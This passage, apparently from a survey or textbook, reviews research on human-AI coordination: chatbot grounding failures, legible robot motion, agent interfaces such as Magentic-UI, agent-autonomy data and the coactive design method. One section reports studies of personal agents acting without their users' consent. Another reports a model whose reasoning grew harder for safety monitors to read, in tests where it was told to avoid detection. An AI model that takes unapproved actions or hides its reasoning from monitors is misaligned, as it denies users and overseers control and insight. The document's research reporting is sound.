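Language models make such experiments easier because they can take part in ordinary conversation, the activity that Clark studied. In 2004, a machine might have failed to establish common ground simply because it could not follow what people said. That explanation is much less convincing for a modern chatbot.

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) compares logs from two chatbot services, WildChat and Bing Chat, with MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations in which a person played the assistant. A language model labelled each turn by its role in building mutual understanding, such as asking for clarification, following up or correcting a misunderstanding. The labels agreed reasonably well with those of human annotators.

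Users clarified in 6% of their turns and the chatbots in 2%. Users also asked about sixteen times as many follow-up questions as the chatbots did. The follow-up gap is more telling, because users of the human assistants asked only 1.7 times as many as the assistants did. The human assistants clarified about as often as the chatbots, but the chatbots' users had more to clear up. They corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of their turns, against 3% for users of the human assistants. The chatbots also gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns, against 5% for the human assistants. These comparisons are only rough because the tasks differed between the collections.

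Misunderstandings tended to persist. In WildChat, the chance that a user's turn dealt with a misunderstanding was 12% at the start of a conversation, but 30% if the user's previous turn had dealt with one. Shaikh and colleagues describe this as compounding, although some requests may be hard to explain and cause misunderstandings at every turn.

Shaikh and colleagues then built a test called RIFTS from about 1,700 opening requests in WildChat. A model had to ask for clarification, ask a follow-up question or answer, depending on what the request needed. The models they tested, from 2024 and early 2025, got 23% right on average, while random guessing would get 33%. They were right on 96% of the requests that needed no question and on about 2% of the rest, because they almost always answered without asking anything.

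A small language model's score rose to 54% when a second model predicted which kind of question was needed and added an instruction to ask it. This suggests that the small model could ask good questions but couldn't tell when to ask them. The result probably overstates how well the remedy works, because Shaikh and colleagues had used the same kind of predictor to choose the test requests. The test also counts an immediate answer as wrong wherever the predictor expected further discussion. Someone who asks what causes tailbone pain may be happy with a list of causes, and answering first can take both sides less effort than a round of questions.

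Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, tested whether partners need less effort as their common ground grows. LVLMs are large vision-language models, which can process images as well as text. The researchers adapted a 1986 experiment by Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs. One partner, the director, sees pictures of twelve baskets in a certain order and describes them in a text chat. The other, the matcher, picks them out of a set of sixteen and puts them in the same order. The pair does this four times with the same baskets in different orders. The AI partner was OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

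The baskets have no obvious names, so the partners have to invent some. One human pair settled on "scary rodent" for one basket by the third round. The table shows the average trend over the four rounds, where "no clear change" means the trend was not statistically significant.

| Director | Matcher | Pairs | Accuracy in round 1 | Accuracy, change per round | Words used, change per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
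| Person | Person | 32 | About 80% | Up 4 points | Down 75 |
| Person | AI | 22 | Lowest of the four groups | No clear change | No clear change |
| AI | Person | 17 | About 85% | Down 15 points | No clear change |
| AI | AI | 18 | About 92% | Down 5 points | No clear change |

Only the human pairs improved, and they wrote less as they did. Human matchers typically answered "ok" or "got it". AI matchers tended to repeat the director's whole description, which gave evidence of understanding but took far more effort than the situation needed. AI directors kept adding new words to descriptions that had already worked. Some human matchers tried asking them questions, then gave up.

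Zeng and colleagues conclude that the model showed no ability to build common ground. But accuracy fell partly because the AI director sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order in later rounds. Losing its place in the task is a different failure from not knowing what its partner understood.

Zeng and colleagues had also switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning to keep its replies quick. In follow-up tests with reasoning switched on, pairs of AIs mostly stayed above 90% in all four rounds but were still long-winded. Each of these tests was run only once or twice, and none included a person. The evidence that the model wasted its partner's effort is therefore stronger than the evidence that it could not keep track of the baskets.

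The Basic Compact also raises the question of whether a machine can tell what its user has agreed to. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, studied personal agents, which remember past conversations and act on a user's behalf. In one example, an agent offers to decline all future cold sales pitches without consulting the user. The user accepts in one version of the conversation and changes the subject without answering in another. When a pitch arrives weeks later, the agent should decline it only if the user accepted the offer, and otherwise ask.

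Chen and colleagues wrote 160 scenarios of this kind and counted an agent correct only if it got both versions right. They combined four language models with six ways of handling memory, from no memory to the full conversation. The best combinations got 23% of the pairs right, and most got less than 15%. An agent that tossed a coin to decide whether to act or ask would get about 25%. The agents scored lower because they tended to do the same thing in both versions.

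Even with the full conversation history, DeepSeek-Flash got only 7% of the pairs right. When the researchers instead gave it a summary that included whether the user had accepted each proposal, it got 41%. With reasoning switched on, a summary of this kind raised the score to 73%, while reasoning about the proposals alone achieved almost nothing.

Two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, saved the error in memory, which carried it into every later conversation. Of the ignored proposals they stored, they recorded 86% to 100% as confirmed information or facts about the user. This is the fundamental breakdown that Klein and colleagues described, with the machine mistaking silence for agreement.

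Chen and colleagues' remedy is a ledger that records who proposed an arrangement, whether the user accepted it and where it applies. The agent must check it before taking any action with real consequences. With the full conversation available, the ledger and the check raised DeepSeek-Flash's score from 6% to 56%. With one of the memory systems, the share of actions the agent took without permission fell from 30% to 9%. The ledger is close to the restricted kind of Compact that the 2004 authors hoped for, in which engineers write out the terms and the software enforces them. The conversations were artificial and the models were mostly small, cheap ones, so larger models may need the ledger less.

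Real users often agree without saying so. In WildChat, they accepted 41% of the assistants' proposals only implicitly, for instance by carrying on as if the matter were settled, and did not respond to another 24%. The agents that Chen and colleagues tested reacted to implicit acceptance and to no response in much the same way. An agent designed to count only explicit acceptance would keep asking about things its user thought they had settled, and coordination would take more effort. If designers counted implicit acceptance too, the agent would have to tell whether a user had agreed or simply moved on, as the brigade commander had to with his staff.

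## Observability, predictability and directability

When a user moves on without responding to an AI agent's proposal, the agent has to guess whether the user accepted it. Users often have to guess about machines too. They need to know what a machine is doing, what it will do next and how to change that.

In 2002, Christoffersen and Woods named two properties a machine needs to be a team player. Observability meant that users can see what automated agents are doing and will do next, in relation to the controlled process. Directability meant that users can redirect the agents fluently when they see a need to step in. Christoffersen and Woods wanted designers to build in both from the start.

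Their definition of observability already included the machine's next action. The ten challenges made predictability a separate requirement, and in 2014 Johnson and colleagues combined observability, predictability and directability. They defined each property for both the person and the machine, so a designer also has to consider what the machine needs from the person.

| Property | What the person needs | What the machine needs | Challenges |
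|---|---|---|---|
| Observability | To see the machine's relevant status and what it knows about the team, the task and the surroundings | To notice and interpret the person's signals | 5, 6, 9 |
| Predictability | To be able to rely on the machine's actions when planning | To take the person's likely actions into account when planning | 3 |
| Directability | To be able to change what the machine does | To be able to influence what the person does, for example with a warning | 4 |

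A system can be predictable without being very observable. A dishwasher's owner knows when it will finish but can see almost nothing of what it is doing. Observability does not guarantee predictability either, since parents can watch everything a toddler does without being able to predict what will happen next.

### Observability

Challenge 5 requires a machine to make its targets, state, abilities, intentions and upcoming actions obvious to the people working with it. People often work out what a colleague is thinking by imagining themselves in the same position. This works badly with machines, which may arrive at the same action by a completely different process. The challenge contradicts the advice developers sometimes get that people should barely notice good automation.

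In 2001, the roboticist Terrence Fong built a system in which a robot could ask its operator for help. The robot could steer around obstacles but was unreliable at judging whether it could drive through one. When it was uncertain, it sent a picture of the obstacle to the operator's handheld computer with a yes-or-no question and acted on the answer. If the operator didn't answer in time, the robot decided for itself. The operator got the one piece of information needed to help, when help was useful.

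As an example of failure, Johnson and colleagues cite a 2007 field study by Stubbs, Hinds and Wettergreen, in which scientists worked remotely with a robot in a desert. The scientists could not watch the robot carry out their commands, so when something went wrong they lacked the context to identify the problem. They also had trouble understanding why the robot made certain decisions, and only the robot could perform some actions. Johnson and colleagues interpret these complaints as problems of observability, predictability and directability, although the study used different terms.

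Under challenge 6, machines should also interpret people's signals, including subtle ones such as a pause or a sudden change of pace. Suppose a user approves ten of an agent's actions within a second each, then hesitates for a minute before approving the eleventh. A human assistant would probably ask what was wrong, but software that records only the clicks would treat all eleven approvals alike.

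Under Challenge 9, the machine must also help to manage attention. Even if it displays everything, a person may miss an important change that is one line among two hundred. The machine should draw attention to itself when it is having trouble, taking extreme action or nearing the limit of what it can do. The Comair autopilot signalled none of these before it disconnected. A machine should also be able to tell when the person is struggling but has not yet failed.

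### Predictability

Predictability means that others can reasonably rely on a party's actions when deciding on their own actions. Under Challenge 3, predictability is mutual, so the machine also has to anticipate what people will do. The parties can achieve this by agreeing in advance, as in a Basic Compact, or by having models of each other. Johnson and colleagues stress that a model can be very simple, such as a symbol on a screen whose meaning the operator learned in training.

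The team that developed coactive design used a preview when it controlled a simulated humanoid robot in a 2013 competition. Before the robot moved its arm, the operator saw a virtual arm in the position it would take, coloured green if the robot could reach that position and red if it could not. The operator could therefore tell that a command would fail before giving it. In the blocks game, by contrast, the most autonomous agent picked its next colour without announcing it, and its partner often ended up holding a block of the same colour.

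People usually trust simple, fixed mechanisms more quickly than complex ones. This is a problem for designers, because the abilities that make a machine more useful in unusual situations also give it more possible actions, which makes it harder for its user to predict.

### Predictable and legible motion

Johnson and colleagues use "predictability" for two properties that Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa distinguished in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (2013). Predictable motion is what observers expect if they already know the goal. Legible motion lets observers who don't know the goal make the opposite inference, working it out quickly and confidently from the movement.

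*Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) uses handwriting to illustrate the difference between predictability and legibility. People write clearly when someone else has to read their writing, but use their habitual scrawl in a diary. A friend who opened the diary would expect the scrawl, so it is predictable but not legible.

The mathematics starts from the idea that observers expect others to act efficiently. Let C be the cost of a path, for instance its length. If the hand starts at S and the observer knows that the goal is G, the most predictable path is the cheapest one:

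predictable path = the path from S to G with the lowest C

Its predictability score is exp(−C), so the score falls quickly as the path gets more expensive.

For legibility, the observer has seen only the first part of the movement, from S to some point Q, and has to infer the goal. Bayes' rule, which shows how to update a belief on new evidence, gives

P(G | movement so far) ∝ P(movement so far | G) × P(G)

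where P(G) is how likely the observer thought the goal was beforehand. Dragan and Srinivasa assume that a path becomes exponentially less likely as its cost rises. If we keep only the cheapest way of completing each movement, the rule reduces to

P(G | movement so far) ∝ exp(−D) × P(G)

D = C(S to Q, as observed) + Cmin(Q to G) − Cmin(S to G)

Here Cmin is the lowest cost of any path between two points, and D is the size of the detour the hand would have made if it were heading for G. The observer favours the goal with the smallest D.

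Suppose two cups stand 40 cm in front of a robot's hand, one 5 cm to the left of centre and the other 5 cm to the right. The robot wants the right-hand cup, but an observer initially thinks it is equally likely to want either. The table compares three paths, and each path's cost is its length in centimetres. The slight bend moves the hand 5 cm to the right over the first 10 cm of forward travel and then straight ahead. The wide swing moves it 15 cm to the right over the first 10 cm and then cuts back to the cup.

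| Path | Length | Probability of the right-hand cup, 10 cm forward | Probability, 20 cm forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 40.3 cm | 60% | 77% |
| Slight bend | 41.2 cm | 84% | 91% |
| Wide swing | 49.7 cm | 99% | 99% |

The straight path is the most predictable, but a quarter of the way along the observer can do little better than guess. The slight bend costs less than a centimetre and makes the goal much clearer, although its predictability score is only 42% of the straight path's. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) gives a score for a whole movement, in which f(t) is a weight that emphasises its early moments:

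legibility = ∫ P(true goal | movement up to time t) f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt

The wide swing would easily get the best result by this score. But Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, tested such paths on people with no experience of robots and found that exaggeration helped only up to a point. Beyond it, the movement confused people and made them less confident about the robot's goal. A likely reason is that the formula includes only the two cups, while a person who sees the hand swing far to the side may suspect a third target or a fault. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limited how far the robot could depart from the expected path.

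The formula also depends on the cost function that the observer expects the robot to minimize, and the robot has to guess that function. Dragan and Srinivasa call finding it a key challenge. A robot arm with stiff joints might move most efficiently along a curved path, while a person watching it expects a straight line.

Predictable and legible motion are the same when the efficient path to one goal would make no sense as a path to any other. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, give the example of a corridor, where a robot moving efficiently towards one end cannot be heading for the other. But someone walking towards the robot already knows which end it is heading for, and mainly wants to know on which side it will pass.

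Goyal and colleagues tested this with 45 people, who walked up and down a hallway putting stickers on a board at each end while a wheeled robot came the other way. They compared a robot that signalled its destination with one that signalled which side it would pass on. People moved more smoothly with the robot that signalled its side, and found it more competent and less tiring to deal with, particularly when it updated the side as the encounter developed. Every version used the same control method, so the difference probably came from what the motion conveyed. A robot can therefore signal its intent clearly without giving people the information they need.

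A second study, also with 45 people, looked at distracted pedestrians. In their model, Goyal and colleagues divide the cost by a number that represents inattention. If that number is 4 in the cup example, the slight bend gives the right-hand cup a probability of only 60% at the first point, the same as the straight path gives an attentive observer. At extreme inattention, every goal looks equally likely. In the hallway, legible motion still helped distracted people walk smoothly, but their ratings of the robot did not consistently show a benefit.

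In most earlier studies, people watched a robot without having to get past it. But in *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan (2015) tested physical collaboration and reported that predictable and legible motion improved task performance, made collaboration more fluent, and raised trust and comfort.

### Directability

Directability covers explicit commands, such as assigning a task, and gentler influences, such as a suggestion or a warning likely to change someone's mind. Challenge 4 mentions only people directing machines. Johnson and colleagues add the reverse, where the machine asks for help or alerts someone, and they think negotiating goals could count as people and machines directing each other.

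In 2004, one way to make software agents directable was to give them policies. These are rules about what the agents may do, and people can change them while the agents are running. For example, a hospital might forbid its delivery robots to use the main lift during visiting hours. Nobody has to rewrite the robots' code, and the rule applies even to a robot that is working badly. The rule also makes the robots more predictable, since everyone knows they won't be in that lift at those times.

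The team in the 2013 competition learned why directability matters while developing a script for grasping a hose. They first recorded the robot's movements during a successful grasp and replayed them. Neither the robot nor the operator could check the grip during the replay, so the script often failed. The second version ran one step at a time and showed the operator each step beforehand. The operator could now see a mistake coming, but could only abort and record a new script. The third version let the operator change, repeat or skip any step, and the team kept it.

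Making the script observable and predictable helped the operator notice a problem but gave them no good way to fix it. Conversely, a machine with a stop button but no display is directable in principle, but its operator has to guess when to press the button.

People also give better directions when they understand what a machine is trying to do. According to *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025), earlier studies found that legible motion can elicit more informative feedback. If a robot's motion shows early on that it is reaching for the wrong cup, a person can correct it then, whereas a straight, ambiguous reach may leave the person unsure what to correct until the hand has nearly arrived.

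### Why more is not always better

The three properties can conflict, so a designer may not be able to maximise all of them. Adaptation is the clearest case, as the 2004 article on the ten challenges acknowledged. For instance, if a program moves the most frequently chosen commands to the top of a menu, a user who has learned where they were has to search for them again. The article also warned that such confusion may make operators less willing to adapt to the machine.

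The hallway study is a partial exception, since the robot that adapted its passing side did best. People could see the adaptation in the robot's movement, and both parties had to settle on a side within a few seconds. Software that quietly changes its behaviour over several months gives its user no such cue. The result suggests that people can cope with adaptation if they can see it happening, though the study did not test that directly.

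Making a machine easier to direct can also make it less predictable to everyone except the person directing it. If any of five engineers can redirect a shared software agent at any time, the other four cannot rely on the plan they saw that morning. The agent can notify them of each change, but then they have more messages to read.

Warnings present a similar difficulty. Machines usually signal trouble with an alarm that goes off when a reading crosses a fixed threshold. Suppose an autopilot warns the crew whenever it turns the control wheel by more than ten degrees. In gusty weather it might warn them every minute, and they would learn to ignore it. In calm air, a slow fuel leak might take a long time to require ten degrees of correction, so the warning would come late. Raising the threshold reduces the false alarms but delays the useful one, and lowering it does the reverse.

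A better autopilot would report corrections that are unusual for the conditions, such as a four-degree correction that had been growing for ten minutes in still air. This rule would be much harder to program than a threshold, and harder for the crew to anticipate.

Johnson and colleagues conclude that a designer should aim for enough of each property to support the ways the parties depend on each other, rather than the maximum or the minimum. They point out that what a machine leaves out matters as much as what it shares, because too much information can be as big a problem as too little. Fong's robot met this standard by sending the operator one picture and one question instead of streaming all its sensor data. A single signal can also serve several needs. For example, regular progress updates show people how the work is going and when it is finished.

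Designers need a way to work out how much observability, predictability and directability is enough. Johnson and colleagues derive this from a table showing who depends on whom for each part of the task.

### A shared plan for AI agents

These questions are more pressing for AI agents because they can take many actions quickly and out of sight. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) present Magentic-UI, a research prototype from Microsoft that browses the web, writes code and handles files on a user's behalf. They don't organise its features around the three properties, but the features match them closely.

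In the system built by Mozannar and colleagues, a user types a request and the agent writes a plan as a list of steps in ordinary language. The user can edit the steps or ask for changes, and the agent doesn't act until the user accepts the plan. A plan written as a computer program would have allowed more complicated procedures, but many users couldn't have read it. The researchers gave up some flexibility so that the user and the agent could work from the same document.

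While the agent works, the screen shows a progress bar, a summary of each step and the agent's browser, with a preview of its next click. The user can pause the agent at any point, take over the browser and hand it back. For example, if the agent cannot get past a test that blocks automated visitors, the user can complete it.

The agent also asks permission for risky actions. Developers label each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. The agent always asks before uploading a file and never asks before scrolling. For possibly irreversible actions, such as clicking a button, a second language model judges whether the user needs to approve. When it comes to asking the user other questions, Mozannar and colleagues told the agent to interrupt as little as possible. They chose the wording of this instruction by trying out the system, because they had no objective measure of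 the right moment to interrupt.

One experiment tested the value of help by having a language model simulate the user. On 162 questions that required web searches and work with files, the agent got 30.3% right by itself and 51.9% when the simulated user had notes on how to solve each one. The agent asked for help in only 10% of the tasks. When a more capable model simulated the user without notes, the agent got 42.6% right.

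Mozannar and colleagues consider these figures a lower bound on the value of human help, because real people can step in without being asked, but there are reasons to doubt this. The simulated user also supplied the final answer whenever the agent failed to, which happened in 18% of tasks in the experiment with notes, so some of the gain came from having a second system. It also examined every plan it received, which real users may not do.

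Twelve people then spent an hour with the system, running three tasks at once. They were ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes and comparing ticket prices for an aquarium. Most found it easy to use, and many liked editing the plan beforehand, often to add personal preferences. But only five said they would like to use it frequently. Their complaints show where each property fell short:

- Observability: three people found the agent's reasoning too wordy, and five found its plans wordy or crammed several ideas into one step. Two had trouble working out what had happened when they returned to a task after a break.
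- Predictability: three were disappointed that the agent had not taken their changes to the plan into account. One remarked that "it had a set idea of what it wanted to do".
- Directability: four wanted a third option besides approving or refusing an action, and four wanted to go back to an earlier step, change it and continue from there.

The request for a third option shows that approval gives a person limited control. At level 5 of the Sheridan-Verplank scale, a person can only approve or refuse the computer's suggestion. A user who wants the pizza with a different topping has to refuse the order and explain, or accept the topping offered.

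Six participants thought the agent need not have asked before adding something to a shopping basket, but nearly everyone who discussed payments wanted it to ask about those. Three objected to approving a change of plan they had just requested. Yet five wanted more questions when the request was vague. One wished the agent had asked about budget and diet before recommending restaurants. Whether people felt well served therefore depended less on how many questions the agent asked than on whether the answers were already obvious.

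People who saw a problem did not always think it worth correcting. One participant noticed that the agent was getting aquarium prices from an unofficial website, which defeated the purpose, but decided to trust it anyway. The study had only twelve participants, too few to show how common this is.

### When users approve and when they interrupt

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has much more data on how people use such controls. It covers the use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, between late 2025 and early 2026. By default, the agent asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch to automatic approval and can interrupt the agent while it is working.

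People with fewer than 50 sessions of experience approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to more than 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks something or is interrupted.

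Anthropic's explanation is that people supervise differently as they gain experience. Beginners check each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. Anthropic concludes that good oversight means being in a position to intervene when it matters, rather than approving every action. This is close to Christoffersen and Woods's 2002 concept of directability, though theirs also requires that the user can recognise when to intervene.

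The Decoder interprets the same figures less favourably, noting that experienced users give the agent more freedom but don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions are accurate, because the interruption rate nearly doubled but more than nine turns in ten still ran without interruption. The data don't show how many of those turns should have been interrupted, or how many interruptions caught a real mistake. Beginners can also stop an action by refusing to approve it, so the interruption rate understates how much they direct the agent. People who reach 750 sessions presumably find the agent useful, so they may have trusted it more from the beginning.

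Longer turns are also harder to review. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which a user can easily look over. But the longest turns (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Someone who returns after 45 minutes needs a good account of what the agent did, as Magentic-UI's users found on a smaller scale.

The agent also stopped to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it asked more often than people interrupted it. The table shows the main reasons the agent asked and people interrupted, which Claude itself sorted into categories.

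| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
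| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

The agent most often stops to ask the person to choose, and the person most often supplies facts that the agent lacked. Both are ways of directing the other party. Only 11% of the agent's stops were requests for permission, the kind of exchange that autonomy levels describe best. Anthropic cautions that the agent may stop at the wrong moments and ask unnecessary questions.

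Anthropic sells the product it was studying, and almost half of the agent activity it could see on its wider platform was software engineering. A programmer can test code and undo a bad change, so interrupting an agent late does relatively little harm. The same habits would be riskier for someone whose agent sends payments or emails to customers.

### Reading an agent's reasoning

A plan and a record of actions show what an agent intends and what it has done, but they may not explain why. Many current language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Developers use other software to monitor it for signs that a model is about to do something it shouldn't. The chain of thought gives the people supervising a model a form of observability that no autopilot offered.

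The ability to monitor a model's reasoning may not last. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with its GPT-6 Astra model in September, reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to avoid detection, so it doesn't show how often the model would do so in ordinary use. OpenAI still takes the trend seriously and wants ways of checking its models that don't rely only on their written reasoning.

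In the same overview, OpenAI describes Astra as better aligned than Sol, meaning that it behaves more as its developers intend. It was better at staying within what it was permitted to do, and in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. If both findings hold, Astra is more predictable than Sol in one important respect but less observable. The two are hard to separate, because if the monitoring that produced the flags relied on the model's reasoning, some of the drop could reflect reasoning that had become harder to read.

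Fortune (2026) reports a wider worry among outside safety experts about Astra's use of looped Transformers, which run information through the same parts of the network repeatedly. The experts worried less about the effect on Astra's own reasoning than about the precedent, fearing that other companies would take the technique further until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping reasoning open to monitoring.

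Such a standard would mainly serve the developers' monitors, since some of Magentic-UI's users already found a much shorter explanation too long. A monitor can read every word an agent writes, while a user ordering a pizza needs to know the topping, the price and when to object. Because the two need different amounts of information, a designer has to decide separately what each will see.

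## The coactive design method

Coactive design uses the ways people and machines depend on each other to work out what each should be able to see, predict and change. In an early statement of the idea, Johnson and colleagues argued that a machine must at least be aware of the interdependence in its work, take it into account and be able to support it. Both sides need matching abilities. If a pilot has to know a drone's status, the drone must be able to report it, and if a person can help a robot navigate, the robot's navigation software must be able to use that help.

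Johnson and colleagues described a machine as maturing from dependence through independence to interdependence. Drone engineers had worked first on what the aircraft could do and then on how freely they could act. Johnson and colleagues expected the next question to be how several aircraft and their operators could work as a team. Some independence has to come first, but they did not regard it as the final goal.

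An engineer could agree with these ideas and still not know what to build, so the group's 2014 article added exact definitions, a model of how a person and a robot connect, and a procedure centred on a table.

### Capacity, dependence and interdependence

Capacity is the full set of inherent things, including knowledge, skills, abilities and resources, that a party needs to do an activity competently alone. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a robot that fetches a can of soda. It needs to know where the refrigerator is and what the can looks like, and it needs the skills to get there, open the door and pick up the can. It also needs enough battery power and time. If its owner wants the drink within thirty seconds, a slow robot lacks the capacity even if it has the necessary skills.

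A party is dependent if it lacks any of the capacities that the activity requires in a given context, and independent if it has all of them. Neither definition refers to other parties, so the slow robot is dependent even if there is nobody in the building to help it.

Johnson and colleagues define interdependence as the set of complementary relationships that parties rely on to manage required or optional dependencies in joint activity. This is narrower than the everyday meaning, in which two parties are interdependent if each needs the other. They call the shortfall itself dependence and use interdependence for the arrangement that deals with it. Each relationship has a reason, which may be a missing capacity or a rule, such as a robot's duty to get permission before it opens a door. The designer has to invent a remedy for each relationship.

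They illustrate "complementary" with a train. A cargo wagon cannot move without an engine, and the engine needs the wagon to carry the cargo. The coupling has to fit both and bear the load from both sides. The engine and wagon are interdependent only because they have a joint activity, moving the cargo. Without it, the engine could drive away alone.

An interdependence is hard if the parties cannot do the activity without it, and soft if it is optional but improves the result. Two robots that can each lift 50 pounds have a hard interdependence when they move an 80-pound crate together. If the crate weighed 40 pounds, one robot could move it alone, but a second might steady the load, which would be a soft interdependence. Most robotics research at the time dealt with the hard kind.

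A remedy can create a new dependency. When a guide dog leads a blind person, the person needs a way to control where it goes. Johnson and colleagues point out that this need exists only because the person relies on the dog. If a designer meets this need with a set of commands, that creates another, because the person and the dog both have to learn the commands.

The definitions also help clarify common ground. Klein and colleagues' definition of the term leaves open which knowledge is relevant, and Johnson and colleagues propose that the relationships between the parties determine this. The person and the dog need to agree about when to stop at a kerb, but the dog doesn't need to know why the person is going to the bank.

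### The coactive system model

The model builds on Fong's robot, which could ask its operator about obstacles. Fong modelled the robot's perception and reasoning separately so that a person could help with either, for example by telling it whether it was looking at rocks or whether it could drive through them.

In Fong's model, help goes only from the person to the robot. Johnson and colleagues make the person a full participant, who has internal processes like the robot's and may be able to sense and act on the world directly. The robot can therefore also help the person. They also allow help with any process, not just perception and reasoning. Someone helps you sense by mentioning that a local shop has the book you want, and helps you act by holding a door open. Their model assumes no fixed order of steps, since a new observation might change a plan, a decision or an action in progress.

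The method's most important change is to separate each party's own task work from the teamwork. It places an interface between the person and the robot, consisting of everything that lets the two observe, predict and direct each other. The robot and the person can work in completely different ways internally, as long as both meet the interface's requirements. In principle, an engineer could replace the robot's planning software without redesigning the teamwork.

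The separation has limits, because a good screen cannot make up for software that nobody can redirect. If a planner only lets an operator accept or discard a whole plan, the operator cannot change one step, however clearly the screen displays it. Johnson and colleagues therefore want the interface requirements to shape the robot's autonomous abilities as well as the operator's display.

### Building an interdependence analysis table

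Designers identify the relationships that could support the activity, select and build mechanisms for them, and evaluate how each change affects everything else. They usually repeat these three processes several times.

Identification produces the interdependence analysis table. The designer needs an ordinary task analysis, knowledge of the team members and their abilities, and an idea of the situation they will face. The designer then fills in the table from left to right:

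1. Break the task into subtasks, to a suitable level of detail.
2. List the capacities that each subtask requires, such as what someone has to sense, know, decide or do.
3. Name the alternative ways of staffing the work. Each alternative has one column for the performer, who does the subtask, and one for each supporter, who might help. Changing the performer gives another alternative.
4. Colour each cell to rate that party's capacity to perform or to support.

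The same four colours mean different things in the two kinds of column.

| Colour | Performer's column | Supporter's column |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do the subtask alone | Help could make the work more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not with complete reliability | Help could make the result more reliable |
| Orange | Has some capacity, but not enough | Help is required |
| Red | Has no capacity to do it | Cannot help |

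A robot that sometimes fails to recognise a coffee mug is a yellow performer, and a person who can point out the mug is a yellow supporter. A robot that can lift only 50 pounds is an orange performer if the load is heavier. A robot that cannot open a door is red for that subtask. If a person can find a route without help but a robot can calculate the shortest one much faster, the robot is a green supporter.

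Red in a supporter's column means that the performer has to work without that supporter's help, which is fine if the performer is green. If the performer is orange and every supporter is red, the team cannot do the subtask that way, so the designer has to improve the performer, add someone to the team or choose another alternative. A green performer with an orange supporter would be a contradiction, because a performer that can do the subtask alone does not need help.

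The designer then looks for ways one party could help another. One party may lack a capacity that another can supply, or may be unreliable at something another can check. Parties whose abilities overlap may also be able to help each other, even though neither has to. The designer decides which of these possible relationships to support.

### The obstacle example

Johnson and colleagues show how requirements follow from the ratings using the example of Fong's robot, whose operator could judge obstacles more reliably than the robot could. The table below expands this example. The ratings for the robot's judgement, the person's help with that judgement and the robot's steering come from Johnson and colleagues. The others are illustrative and assume that the person is far away with a slow video link.

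| Subtask | Required capacity | Robot performs | Person supports | Person performs | Robot supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect an obstacle | See the ground ahead | Green | Red | Orange | Orange |
| Judge whether it is passable | Interpret what is there | Yellow | Yellow | Green | Red |
| Drive through or around it | Steer | Green | Red | Yellow | Yellow |

In the left-hand alternative, the robot does everything, and the only useful relationship is in the second row. In the right-hand alternative, the person drives by remote control, depends completely on the robot's camera to detect anything, and could use the robot's help with steering. A designer can also combine the alternatives row by row.

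Suppose the designer chooses to have the robot drive and the person help with the judgement. This is a soft interdependence, since the robot can still make the judgement by itself, only less reliably. Johnson and colleagues derive three requirements from it:

- Observability: the person can judge an obstacle only if they can see it, so the robot has to provide a view.
- Directability: the person's judgement has to change what the robot does.
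- Predictability: the robot has to notify the person when it needs help, before it goes ahead.

Johnson and colleagues say that Fong's solution, a picture with a yes-or-no question, is clearly sufficient, but that other designs could meet the same requirements. For instance, the operator could draw a route on a live video image, which would give the operator more control but require a better connection. The table cannot show which design is better.

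In the example, the robot asks the person only when it is unsure, so it must be able to recognise its own uncertainty, a capacity the table does not list. A robot that confidently mistook a ditch for a shadow would never send the picture, and the person's ability to judge ditches would go unused. The designer could add "recognise when the judgement is doubtful" to the required capacities and rate the robot on it separately.

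### Choosing mechanisms and checking their effects

A designer can almost always meet a requirement in several ways, and Johnson and colleagues expect the choice to remain more of an art than a science. Their main test is whether a mechanism meets the requirements. This is close to Sheridan's view of system design. But coactive design gives the designer a list of requirements to check a design against before anyone builds it, which a level of automation does not.

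Each new mechanism can create, remove or change relationships elsewhere, as the guide dog did. Johnson and colleagues describe the evaluation process as their restatement of the substitution myth for designers. After building a mechanism, the designer uses the table to check the whole system again. The design goes on to conventional tests of human performance only when the relationships look acceptable.

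The obstacle robot shows why one improvement can affect several cells. If engineers make its judgement 99% reliable, the operator will rarely get a question. An operator who gets one question a day may answer slowly or have forgotten what the robot can drive over, so the operator's rating as a supporter could fall while the robot's rating rises. Alternatively, the company may give each operator three robots. Two questions might then arrive at once, and the operator would need to know which robot could safely wait.

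The ratings also change as engineers build the system. A remote operator cannot see anything until there is a video link, so the same person could be rated red before the link is added and yellow afterward.

### Revisions

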